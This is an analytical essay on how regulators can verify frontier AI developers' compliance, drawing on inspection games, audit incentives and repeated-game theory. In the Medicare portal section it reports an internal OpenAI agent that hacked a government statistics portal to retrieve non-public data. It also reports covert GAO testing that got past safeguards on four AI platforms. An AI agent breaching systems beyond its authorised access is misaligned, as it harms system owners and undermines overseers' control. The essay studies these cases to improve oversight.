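Asking for evidence before granting permission helps only if the regulator can tell good evidence from bad. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is much more plausible for some conditions than for others. The table lists six typical conditions, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The delays shown are rough guesses.

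| Condition | Main evidence | How the evidence misleads | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power used** | chip sales, electricity use, data-centre records, hardware measurements | busy chips do not reveal what they are working on | days to months |
| **Evaluations run** | test logs, repeat tests by outsiders | weak tests, or a tested version that differs from the released one | weeks to months |
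| **Security of model weights** | security audits, staged break-ins, access logs | a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place | months, or for ever |
| **Internal use of unreleased models** | company logs, insiders, incidents | the company chooses which logs to search and show | months |
| **Staff effort** | budgets, staffing records, insiders | people with safety titles may do other work | up to a year |
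| **Intent** | internal messages, testimony | the same conduct fits innocent and guilty motives | years, usually in court |

### From chips to motives

Computing power comes first because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspector can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the running time. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. At 30 per cent, they perform about 0.78 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The inspector can count the chips and the days, but has to get the percentage from the company's records.

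Measurements taken on the hardware would be harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that governments could use to check on large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches are largely independent, so one could catch what another missed. But according to the paper, nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies, so for now a regulator can check mostly paperwork and power bills.

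A regulator can easily confirm that a developer ran an evaluation, and can sometimes repeat it. It is harder to judge whether the evaluation was any good. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Independent evaluators are not guaranteed the access they need to check those judgements.

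Small samples are another source of error. If a safeguard fails once in 100 independent attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tried covert testing in spring 2026. Its investigators used four widely available AI platforms as ordinary customers might and got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours of testing. Developers can't prepare for covert tests. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO accepted Anthropic's points that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results described one moment in time. The GAO's report is dated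 16 October and became public on 18 November, by which time a developer could have repaired the safeguards or let them get worse.

Covert testing doesn't help with the security of model weights. A regulator can hire a team to attempt a break-in, and if the team succeeds, the regulator knows that the security can be breached. A failed attempt shows only that this team couldn't get in, since a real thief may be more skilled or may already work for the company. Access logs might show a theft, but only if somebody reads them and the thief has not altered them.

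For internal use of unreleased models, the regulator depends on the developer's logs and on staff who are willing to talk. Staff see much that an outside auditor would not, and they see it early. However, former employees told the MPs that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage people from raising concerns, as the Society for Computers & Law also reports. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. Insiders can also be wrong, because employees know their own team best and someone who has lost an argument about safety may sincerely overstate what was at stake.

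A promise about staff effort, such as putting a certain share of researchers on safety, is hard to check even with plenty of records, because the company decides what counts as safety work. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions better improves both safety and the product, and can honestly log the hours under either. Intent is even harder to check, because the regulator may have to wait for a lawsuit to see the relevant messages. The regulator does better to ask for something it can inspect, such as a working shutdown procedure, than to set conditions on effort or motive.

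### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia illustrates the delays when a regulator relies on a developer to report what its internal models did. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in internal use, without the usual safeguards of a released model, was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, recounts that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

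After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI began searching billions of agent runs for misbehaviour by its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its security team had documented the Medicare portal incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

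The news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, another 29 before it told the agency, and the last nine inside the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes the company's explanation for the 29 days, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since too many unconfirmed reports would not leave a regulator better informed, but four weeks is a long time to leave a security hole in a government server without telling its owner.

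A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that earlier period, the regulator would have to require developers to search their logs regularly, and check that they do. Services Australia appears to have learned of the break-in only from the email, although it could then compare OpenAI's account with its own logs.

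In this case, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and officials rated the impact as low. But the government also had reasons to keep quiet. While the agency was investigating, its head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A bargain that depends on the public learning about incidents can therefore fail even when the regulator and the developer both know about them.

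Australia's government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, CNA reports in *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. According to Piper Alderman, the 18 recommendations include making incident reporting mandatory and exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

Such protections address a developer's incentive to conceal incidents. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the fine for an incident is 20 whether the developer reports it or the regulator finds it, and that the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding an unreported incident. The developer then pays 20 if it reports but only 4 on average if it stays silent. To make reporting the better choice through penalties alone, the regulator would have to fine a concealed incident more than 100.

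The alternative is to make reporting less risky for companies. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on companies' mandatory reports to certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The committee accepts some loss of deterrence so that authorities hear about more incidents. That seems worthwhile for accidents the regulator would otherwise never hear about, but not for deliberate breaches it would have found anyway.

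### The inspection game

A regulator can inspect instead of waiting for reports, but inspections cost money. Game theorists first studied this problem for arms control. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation modelled it in 1962, Michael Maschler extended the model in 1966, and Rudolf Avenhaus later applied such games to nuclear safeguards, where measurement errors can hide a small diversion of material.

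In the running example, the developer earns 6 by keeping the safeguard and 10 by skipping it, so the temptation is 4. The regulator now chooses whether to inspect, and inspecting lowers its payoff by 1. An inspection detects a skipped safeguard with probability 0.8, and the developer then incurs a penalty of 20. Detection raises the regulator's payoff by 10, perhaps because it comes in time to avoid the fall from 5 to −5. The average payoffs, again illustrative, are:

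| | Developer keeps the safeguard | Developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | developer 6, regulator 4 | developer −6, regulator 2 |
| **Regulator does not inspect** | developer 6, regulator 5 | developer 10, regulator −5 |

No pair of fixed choices by the regulator and the developer is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer keeps the safeguard, and the regulator pays for inspections that find nothing. If the regulator stops inspecting, the developer starts skipping the safeguard, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

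Let x be the share of rounds in which the regulator inspects. The developer gains 4 by skipping and expects to pay x × 0.8 × 20, or 16x. It is indifferent when 16x = 4, so x = 0.25. Let y be the share of rounds in which the developer skips. An inspection costs the regulator 1 and gains it an average of y × 0.8 × 10, or 8y. The regulator is indifferent when 8y = 1, so y = 0.125. The developer therefore breaks its promise in one round in eight, even though the penalty is five times what it gains by skipping.

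Suppose lawmakers double the penalty to 40. The developer's condition becomes 32x = 4, so the inspection rate falls by half, to 0.125. The penalty does not appear in the regulator's condition, so the violation rate stays at 0.125. The regulator's average payoff also stays at 3.75, because its savings from fewer inspections are offset by the loss from catching fewer violations.

Cheaper or more effective inspections do reduce violations. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate would halve to 0.0625. The rate would also fall if the regulator gained more from catching a violation. Real agencies do not randomize inspections to keep companies indifferent between complying and violating, so it may be better to read the equilibrium as the long-run average of a familiar cycle, in which inspectors relax after some quiet years and companies notice and violate more often.

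### Committing to a rate

The result changes if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate before the developer chooses. Maschler studied an inspector who can announce a strategy and be sure that the other side believes it. If the regulator commits to inspecting in 26 per cent of rounds, a developer that skips the safeguard gains 4 but loses 4.16 in expected penalties, so it keeps its promise every time. The regulator spends 0.26 a round on inspections, and its payoff rises from 3.75 to 4.74.

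A higher penalty now helps too. With a penalty of 40, the regulator can commit to a rate just above 12.5 per cent and still deter every violation, at half the cost.

The hardest part for the regulator is sticking to the inspection rate. Once the developer complies, every inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so the finance ministry will eventually question the expense. A legislature can help by setting a minimum inspection rate in law and protecting the budget for it, and the agency can publish how many inspections it has done. The regulator should make the rate public but keep the inspection dates secret.

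Dresher's model shows why secrecy about dates matters when inspections are scarce. Suppose the regulator can afford one inspection in two quarters, the developer will cheat at most once, and an inspection is certain to catch cheating in that quarter. The regulator scores 1 for a catch, −1 for a missed violation and 0 if nothing happens. If the developer can predict the date, it cheats in the other quarter, and the regulator scores −1. The regulator does best by inspecting in the first quarter with probability one third and otherwise saving the inspection for the second, which raises its average score to −1/3. It waits more often because an early inspection leaves the developer free to cheat in the second quarter. An agency with a small budget and several developers to watch faces the same problem on a larger scale.

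### Inspecting according to the record

A regulator can also get more out of its inspections by aiming them at companies that have misbehaved. The economist Winston Harrington modeled this in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspectors came rarely and seldom imposed fines.

In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the trusted group, and a firm caught violating the rules there is only moved to the watched group. It inspects the watched group often and fines violations, but a firm that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back. A watched firm therefore has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to gain a chance at less frequent inspections.

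Suppose the law caps the fine at 4. Even if the regulator inspected every round, the expected fine for skipping would be 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, which is less than the temptation of 4, so no uniform inspection rate would deter skipping. Suppose instead that the regulator inspects trusted developers in a tenth of rounds and watched ones in every round, and that a watched developer that passes returns to the trusted group with probability 0.25. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 that skips whenever it is trusted and complies whenever it is watched expects a total future cost of about 2.8 from the trusted group and 11.4 from the watched one, so returning to the trusted group is worth about 8.6 to it.

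If this developer skips the safeguard for one round while watched, it gains 0.8, the difference between 4 and 3.2. But its chance of returning next round falls from 0.25 to 0.05, because it can pass only if the inspector misses the violation. It therefore loses 0.2 × 8.6 × 0.8, or about 1.4, which is more than it gains. So it complies, even though the fine alone could never deter it.

However, the developer still skips the safeguard whenever it is in the trusted group, which with these numbers is about 76 per cent of the time. It complies for the other 24 per cent. So much noncompliance might be tolerable if the harm were a modest amount of pollution, but hardly if the safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

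Inspecting the trusted group more often helps up to a point. At an inspection rate of one half, the developer spends about 62 per cent of its time watched and compliant. If the regulator inspects trusted developers in every round too, being trusted is no longer worth enough to motivate compliance, and the developer skips in both groups.

The regulator can do better by imposing another burden on the watched group, such as slower reviews of new models. If it inspects trusted developers half the time, an extra burden of just over 5 a round is enough to make the developer comply in both groups. Harrington's scheme can therefore work for frontier AI, but only if losing the regulator's trust is itself a burden.

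### Paying regulators for what they prevent

The inspection game treats the regulator as one body that bears the harm from violations. Some proposals would instead have private firms do the regulating. In a "regulatory market", the government sets targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) asks how the government should pay these regulators so that they keep investing in the ability to catch unsafe development.

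Each private regulator in the model first decides whether to pay 1 more to be high-quality. A high-quality regulator detects unsafe development with probability 0.6 in the main example, while a low-quality one never detects it. AI companies can see the regulator's quality before they choose how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

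Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch discourages them from investing in quality. Companies behave safely when they can see that their regulator is capable, so that regulator catches nobody and earns −1, while a low-quality regulator earns 0. Once regulators learn to stop investing, the companies become unsafe again. Bova and his co-authors compare this to the position of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, when new risks went largely unnoticed.

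An alternative proposal, "vigilant incentives", has the government pay every regulator a fixed sum, 1.2 in the paper's example, and take it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. When companies are safe only under a capable regulator, a high-quality regulator keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after the extra cost of 1 for being good at the job. A low-quality regulator loses the payment and earns 0. As long as low-quality regulators catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed that extra cost.

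The bounty resembles the payoff of 10 that the regulator in the inspection game gets for catching a violation. In both cases, inspecting is worthwhile only if there are violations to catch, so the inspector would have no reason to inspect if it deterred them all. A public regulator that commits to an inspection rate in advance avoids this problem because it benefits when the developer complies. A private regulator benefits from compliance only if it is also paid in years without violations, as it is under vigilant incentives.

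Bova and colleagues tested bounties and vigilant incentives in simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate whoever is doing better. Bounties had almost no effect on safety. Vigilant incentives made high-quality regulation much more common, though not universal. Sometimes the companies drifted into safe behaviour regardless of the regulator. Regulators then stopped investing because there were no violations to miss, and unsafe behaviour returned.

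A payment of 1.2 also fails if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A high-quality regulator then keeps its payment with probability only 0.6², or 0.36, apparently because companies compete in pairs and it has to catch both. On average it earns 0.43 − 1 = −0.57, less than the 0 it would get by not investing. By the same formula, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make investing worthwhile. The authors warn that larger payments would encourage strict regulation even where the risks are low, which would slow companies down for little benefit.

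Imitation among 50 companies is an odd description of the frontier, where a handful of developers plan years ahead. The paper acknowledges this, and its conclusion about bounties also holds when both sides are fully rational. A more serious problem is that the government can take back a payment only if it finds out what the private regulator missed, so it needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies, as the paper stresses. News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach the prime minister's office, so if the government learns of misses through incidents, it should hold back part of the payment for a year or more.

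### An audit that can only estimate compliance

Most of these models treat compliance as yes-or-no, but in practice a developer can comply partially. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model an audit in which the company chooses how thoroughly to comply and the auditor can only estimate the result. They study machine unlearning, which is removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. European and Chinese law give people a right to have their personal data deleted, but deleting a stored file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

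The paper uses a number, ε, to measure how thorough a deletion is. For any set of models that training might produce, the probability that the unlearned model falls in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability for a model trained without the deleted data, plus a small allowance for failure. The same bound must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and the allowance are both zero, nobody could tell the two apart, and the deletion is complete. An infinite ε means the company has ignored the request.

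The more thoroughly a company deletes data, the worse its model performs. In the paper's formula, the loss in performance is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people want removed and a smaller ε means more thorough deletion. Halving ε doubles the loss, and doubling η quadruples it. The company chooses ε by weighing this loss against the risk of a fine.

The auditor cannot see ε, so it runs several independent tests and declares a violation if the model fails any of them. Adding tests catches more violations but also fails more compliant models. If each test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing poor deletion, five tests together have an 83 per cent chance. But if each test wrongly fails a compliant model 5 per cent of the time, five tests will fail it about 23 per cent of the time.

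One result is that the auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough deletion more expensive, so the company deletes less thoroughly. Sloppy deletion is easier to detect, so the auditor learns more from each inspection. Lin and colleagues note that this fits a recent decline in audits in China, although an agency might also cut audits because it is short of money or has lost interest. Since audits can fall here while compliance gets worse, fewer audits are not a sign that companies are complying.

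The paper also compares undisclosed auditing, in which the two sides choose at the same time, with disclosed auditing, in which the auditor announces its intensity first. Disclosure gives better value for the money spent on enforcement because commitment helps the auditor, as it does in the inspection game. In the paper's experiments with real data, disclosure left both sides better off. The gains over an existing benchmark were, in the best cases, 2,549 per cent for the auditor and 75 per cent for the company, but a percentage as large as the auditor's usually means that the starting figure was small.

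Partial neglect of frontier safeguards is probably a bigger worry than complete neglect. A regulator can fairly easily catch a developer that switches off its misuse monitoring altogether, but a developer that keeps the monitoring and reviews a tenth as many alerts saves much of the cost and looks nearly the same from outside as before.

### Who hires the auditor

An outside auditor's incentives depend on who pays it and who can replace it. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 1 a year from a developer, has a discount factor of 0.8 and expects to lose the client if it writes a critical report. The future business it would give up is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4. If the regulator rechecks one audit in ten and always spots a false report when it does, the penalty for lying has to be more than 40 to outweigh that loss.

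A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports much more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, run with the state regulator in Gujarat, where industrial plants had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random selection of plants, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for being accurate. They were about 80 per cent less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

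The researchers changed several things together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. A second inspector can also remeasure the same chimney, whereas two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate. This makes it easier for a developer to look for an evaluator who will give a favourable opinion.

The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, or assess controls that it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the gaps she describes are real.

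Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers by law, whereas a company can withdraw from the accord. The legal duty prevents a developer from cancelling the audit in a year when it expects a bad result, but it does not make the auditor independent if the developer still picks the firm, negotiates the scope and pays the bill. A state that wanted to follow the Gujarat experiment would assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on all developers and recheck a sample of their work. The list might be short, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them have worked for the companies that build these models.

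A developer can withhold access as well as money. Evaluators need early access to models, and where developers grant it voluntarily, as they do for AISI, an evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may have to wait longer for the next model. Australia's parliamentary committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the companies. A legal right to that access would protect evaluators from this pressure, whoever paid their fees.

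## When do future dealings enforce a promise that cannot be fully observed?

Even an honest auditor with full access will sometimes fail a careful developer and pass a careless one. When the regulator could see every breach, the threat to withdraw permission permanently made any developer with a discount factor δ of at least 0.4 keep its promise. Unreliable evidence weakens that threat because a breach may go unnoticed. It also makes the threat more harmful, because sooner or later the regulator will withdraw permission from a developer that has done nothing wrong.

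Suppose that, in the running example, both sides see a signal at the end of each period in which the developer has permission. The signal is bad with probability p = 0.1 if the developer kept the safeguard and q = 0.5 if the developer skipped it. A bad signal after a kept promise is a false alarm. As before, the developer's illustrative payoffs are 6 for keeping the safeguard and 10 for skipping it.

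### What a bad signal has to cost

Let V be the value to the developer of still having full permission next period, and W the value of its position next period after a bad signal. Skipping the safeguard brings the developer an extra 4 now. It also raises the chance of a bad signal by q − p, and a bad signal costs the developer V − W one period later. The developer therefore keeps the safeguard if

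δ(q − p)(V − W) ≥ 4.

A regulator can make up for poor evidence with a heavier penalty, but only if the evidence has some connection with the developer's conduct. If q = p, it has none, so the left side is zero and no penalty can enforce the promise.

The heaviest loss available is permanent withdrawal, which makes W zero. A developer that always keeps the safeguard then has V = 6 + δ(1 − p)V, so V = 6/(1 − 0.9δ). Putting this into the condition gives

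0.4δ × 6/(1 − 0.9δ) ≥ 4, that is, 2.4δ ≥ 4 − 3.6δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

Noise has raised the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.67. Better detection lowers it again, to about 0.48 if q is 0.9. For any p and q, the developer needs a δ of at least 2/(2 + 3q − 5p), which can be below 1 only if q is more than five-thirds of p. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the signal must detect more than about 17 per cent of breaches for even the most patient developer to keep its word.

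### How long should a suspension last?

At a δ of 0.9, permanent withdrawal deters skipping by a wide margin, but false alarms cut the expected payoff of a developer that always complies by nearly half, from 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60, to 31.6. The first false alarm comes after ten periods on average, and the developer has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 periods without one.

The regulator can instead suspend permission for a fixed number of periods T and then restore it in full. The developer's position after a bad signal is then worth δᵀV. For three periods,

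V = 6 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.729V),

which gives V = 48.2. The same calculation for other lengths, with the value to a developer that complies throughout, looks like this:

| Response to a bad signal | Developer's value | Expected cost of skipping once | Enough to outweigh 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspension for one period** | 55.0 | 2.0 | no |
| **Suspension for two periods** | 51.2 | 3.5 | no |
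| **Suspension for three periods** | 48.2 | 4.7 | yes |
| **Permanent withdrawal** | 31.6 | 11.4 | yes |

A three-period suspension is enough to enforce the promise. The regulator also gains from the shorter punishment, since it earns 5 whenever the developer has permission and complies. Its value is 40.2 with the three-period suspension and 26.3 with permanent withdrawal. Even so, the developer is suspended for about 3 of every 13 periods.

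A lottery would do slightly better than the three-period suspension. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), describe a "tolerant" strategy in which a bad signal leads to permanent punishment only with some probability. In the running example, a two-in-nine chance of permanent withdrawal is just enough to deter skipping and leaves the developer with a value of 50. The suspension yields less because it is a little longer than necessary (about 2.4 periods would be enough).

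*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) explains why such a crude lottery works so well. The paper studies sets of payoffs that are "self-generating", meaning that each payoff in the set can come from sensible choices today plus future payoffs that also belong to the set. Here the developer's values 50 and 0 form such a set. The promise of 50 depends on a future worth either 50 or 0, and the value of 0 depends on a regulator that never permits and a developer that would skip if permitted. The paper also shows that solutions often have a "bang-bang" property, with the future jumping between extremes. A regulator could hardly revoke licences by lottery, but the result suggests that an elaborate scale of intermediate punishments adds little when the evidence is a simple pass or fail.

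A value of 50 equals 5 per period, which is the most the developer can get from any scheme that only switches between compliance and suspension. In general, this maximum is 6 − 4p/(q − p). It doesn't depend on the discount factor, so once the developer is patient enough for the bargain to work, more patience doesn't reduce the waste. With a more patient developer, the regulator can make withdrawal less likely, but the developer loses correspondingly more when it happens.

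Better evidence reduces the waste. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the developer's value from 5 to 5.5 per period, while halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 instead lifts it to about 5.6. So a regulator that already has a workable bargain might gain more from an investigation that clears honest accidents than from a more sensitive test. If the developer isn't patient enough for a bargain, detection matters more, because halving false alarms lowers the required δ only from 0.67 to 0.62.

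Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put a general limit on what such bargains can deter. The gain from a deterred deviation cannot exceed the square root of the product of three factors: δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor; a measure of how detectable the deviation is; and the variance of the player's payoffs in normal play. The variance factor is a difficulty for regulators because, unless detection is perfect, the bargain deters nothing if a developer that complies faces no risk to its income.

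### Every suspension hits a developer that complied

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels. Members see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member secretly produces more, but also if demand is weak. In the model, a price below a set trigger starts a price war, after which the firms go back to cooperating. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war.

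The same reasoning applies to the three-period suspension. If the suspension deters the developer, the developer always keeps the safeguard, and every bad signal is a false alarm. The regulator can work this out, so whenever it suspends permission, it believes the developer kept its promise. It suspends permission anyway because letting the bad signal pass would make it worthwhile for the developer to break the promise next time.

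This is hard to defend in public, and both sides would prefer to cancel it. At the start of a suspension, restoring permission immediately would raise the value of the developer's position from 35.2 to 48.2 and the regulator's from 29.3 to 40.2. But if the developer expects the two sides to cancel suspensions whenever both would gain, it no longer has any reason to keep the safeguard. Economists call this the problem of renegotiation. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) reviews models that differ in how actively the parties set and renegotiate their terms. That difference matters here because a regulator and a handful of developers can talk at any time.

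The regulator could instead replace the suspension with a concession that hurts the developer about as much. With these numbers, the developer has to lose at least 4/(0.9 × 0.4), or about 11.1, next period. An extra safeguard or outside testing may do that much harm to the developer while giving the regulator something it wants, so the regulator has no reason to waive it. The June suspension of Anthropic's models may have been an example, since it ended once the company had made promises about security. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a concession hurts the developer or merely lets both sides save face.

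The example exaggerates the regulator's certainty. Real officials do not know whether a developer has complied, and a suspension gives them time to investigate. If investigations cleared the developer in half of all honest accidents and never cleared a guilty one, they would cut p to 0.05.

### Moving value instead of destroying it

A suspension hurts the developer by destroying something good for both sides, while a fine only moves money between them. Suppose the developer pays 10 after every bad signal and permanently loses its permission if it refuses. Skipping the safeguard then raises the expected fine by 0.4 × 10 = 4, which exactly offsets the gain from skipping it. A developer that complies pays an average of 1 per period and keeps 5, the same as it keeps under the best lottery. The public side receives 6 per period, including the fine, instead of about 4.2.

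No court has to collect the fine. The developer pays it because its future permission is worth more to it than 10, which again requires a δ of at least 2/3. So the fine doesn't extend the bargain to less patient developers, but it makes the bargain much less wasteful. It also survives renegotiation better, because only the developer would want to cancel it. However, the fine has to be large, at two and a half times the temptation.

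Levin (2003) reached a similar conclusion about relational contracts between firms and workers or suppliers. The best such contract can often use the same simple scheme in every period. When one side's effort is hidden, that scheme needs only two levels of pay, one for good results and one for bad. The parties can settle up immediately in money instead of letting the relationship deteriorate. But neither side can credibly promise to pay more than the relationship is worth to it.

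Moving value from one party to another works only if the evidence shows which of them should lose it. Wolitzky's notes give the example of two partners who see only whether their joint project went well. A bad result is equal evidence against both, so making one compensate the other would give the one being compensated a reason to let the project fail. Any punishment therefore has to fall on both partners. This problem does not arise between a regulator and a single developer, because the regulator's own actions are public, but it does when a model runs on another company's servers and the safeguards depend on both companies. A regulator that cannot tell which company let the monitoring lapse has to suspend both or neither.

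### What the folk theorem does and does not promise

The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, states that if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended it to games in which all players see the same imperfect signal of one another's actions. Their main condition is that the players can use the signal to distinguish one player's deviations from another's, as in the example of the fine.

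Noise alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, but the theorem doesn't predict cooperation either. Rasmusen (1992) notes that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. In one equilibrium of the running game, the regulator refuses permission for ever. In another, the developer skips the safeguard 40 per cent of the time and the regulator tolerates it. The developer then averages 7.6 and the regulator 1, which is still better for the regulator than refusing. Two sides in a bad arrangement of this kind may both be behaving rationally, and repetition will not get them out of it.

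The theorem also describes what happens as δ approaches 1, but a real developer has a particular δ. Wolitzky points out that when signals are barely informative, only very large swings in future payoffs provide an incentive, and these require a δ very close to 1. The limit result therefore gives little assurance to a regulator that has weak tests and is dealing with an ordinarily impatient company.

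Nobody knows p and q for a frontier safeguard. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2008), in *Perfect Public Ex-Post Equilibria of Repeated Games with Uncertain Outcomes*, show that a folk theorem can hold even when the players are unsure how signals relate to actions, as long as the evidence meets certain conditions. At a given δ, however, a regulator that misjudges q can still set too short a suspension. If it thinks q is 0.5 and it is really 0.3, a developer that skips loses only about 2.4 from the three-period suspension, and it would take eight periods to deter it. If the developer skips, the regulator would see bad signals in 30 per cent of periods instead of 10, but if it is also unsure about p, it may decide that the test is noisy.

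Having many players creates a different problem. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if the signals reveal very little about any one player, the players must behave in every period almost as if the game were played only once. There are only a few frontier developers, so the result is mainly a reason not to judge them all by an industry-wide incident rate. It would matter more to a scheme that covered the thousands of companies building on their models.

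### When only one side sees the signal

So far, both sides have seen the same evidence. Now suppose the signal is the result of a classified test that only the regulator sees. In equilibrium the regulator expects the developer to have kept the safeguard, so it attributes a bad result to chance. Suspending permission would lower the regulator's payoff by 5 per period. When the signal was public, the regulator still had a reason to suspend, because the developer expected a suspension and would have skipped the safeguard if permission had been restored early. Now the developer doesn't know about the bad result and keeps complying. The regulator therefore does best to say nothing and leave permission in place, and a developer that can predict this will skip the safeguard.

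Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, gives a two-sided version of this argument. If two players privately observe each other with independent errors, there is no equilibrium in which they cooperate in the first period and each strictly prefers its own strategy to any alternative. A player who expects cooperation attributes a bad signal to error and ignores it, so the other can defect without being punished. The result holds even if errors are extremely rare, although cooperation is easy when there are none. Kandori, in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty to the players' lack of common information.

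Theorists have found ways around this, but some of them look fragile. In one family of equilibria, each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which means beliefs about the past no longer matter. Wolitzky calls the realism of these strategies debatable, since a small change in a player's preferences would break the indifference. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines which equilibria hold for every sufficiently high discount factor at once, a reasonable requirement when a regulator cannot measure a developer's patience. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, only the one-shot outcome meets this requirement when signals are private and independent.

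Making the evidence public, or at least available to both sides, is more practical. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) considers companies that agree to share information about security problems but are each tempted to withhold it. It applies a theorem by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima in which the players announce what they have privately seen and then base rewards and punishments on those announcements.

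But the announcements have to be truthful. A regulator that loses 5 per period from a suspension will be inclined to announce good news, while one that keeps the fines will be inclined to announce bad news. It has no reason to lie only if it does equally well whichever it announces. An earlier working paper, *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin 2000), found that when performance is privately observed, the parties have to accept some risk of separating even though both keep to the agreement, because relying only on payments between them would tempt the side judging performance to misreport it.

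It therefore helps if the signal comes from a body that neither collects the fine nor suffers from the suspension, and if that body tells both sides at the same time. Outsiders don't need to see the result. Even under the White House testing framework, which lets both sides keep results secret, the government and the developer can act on a test if both know the result.

### Saving up the evidence

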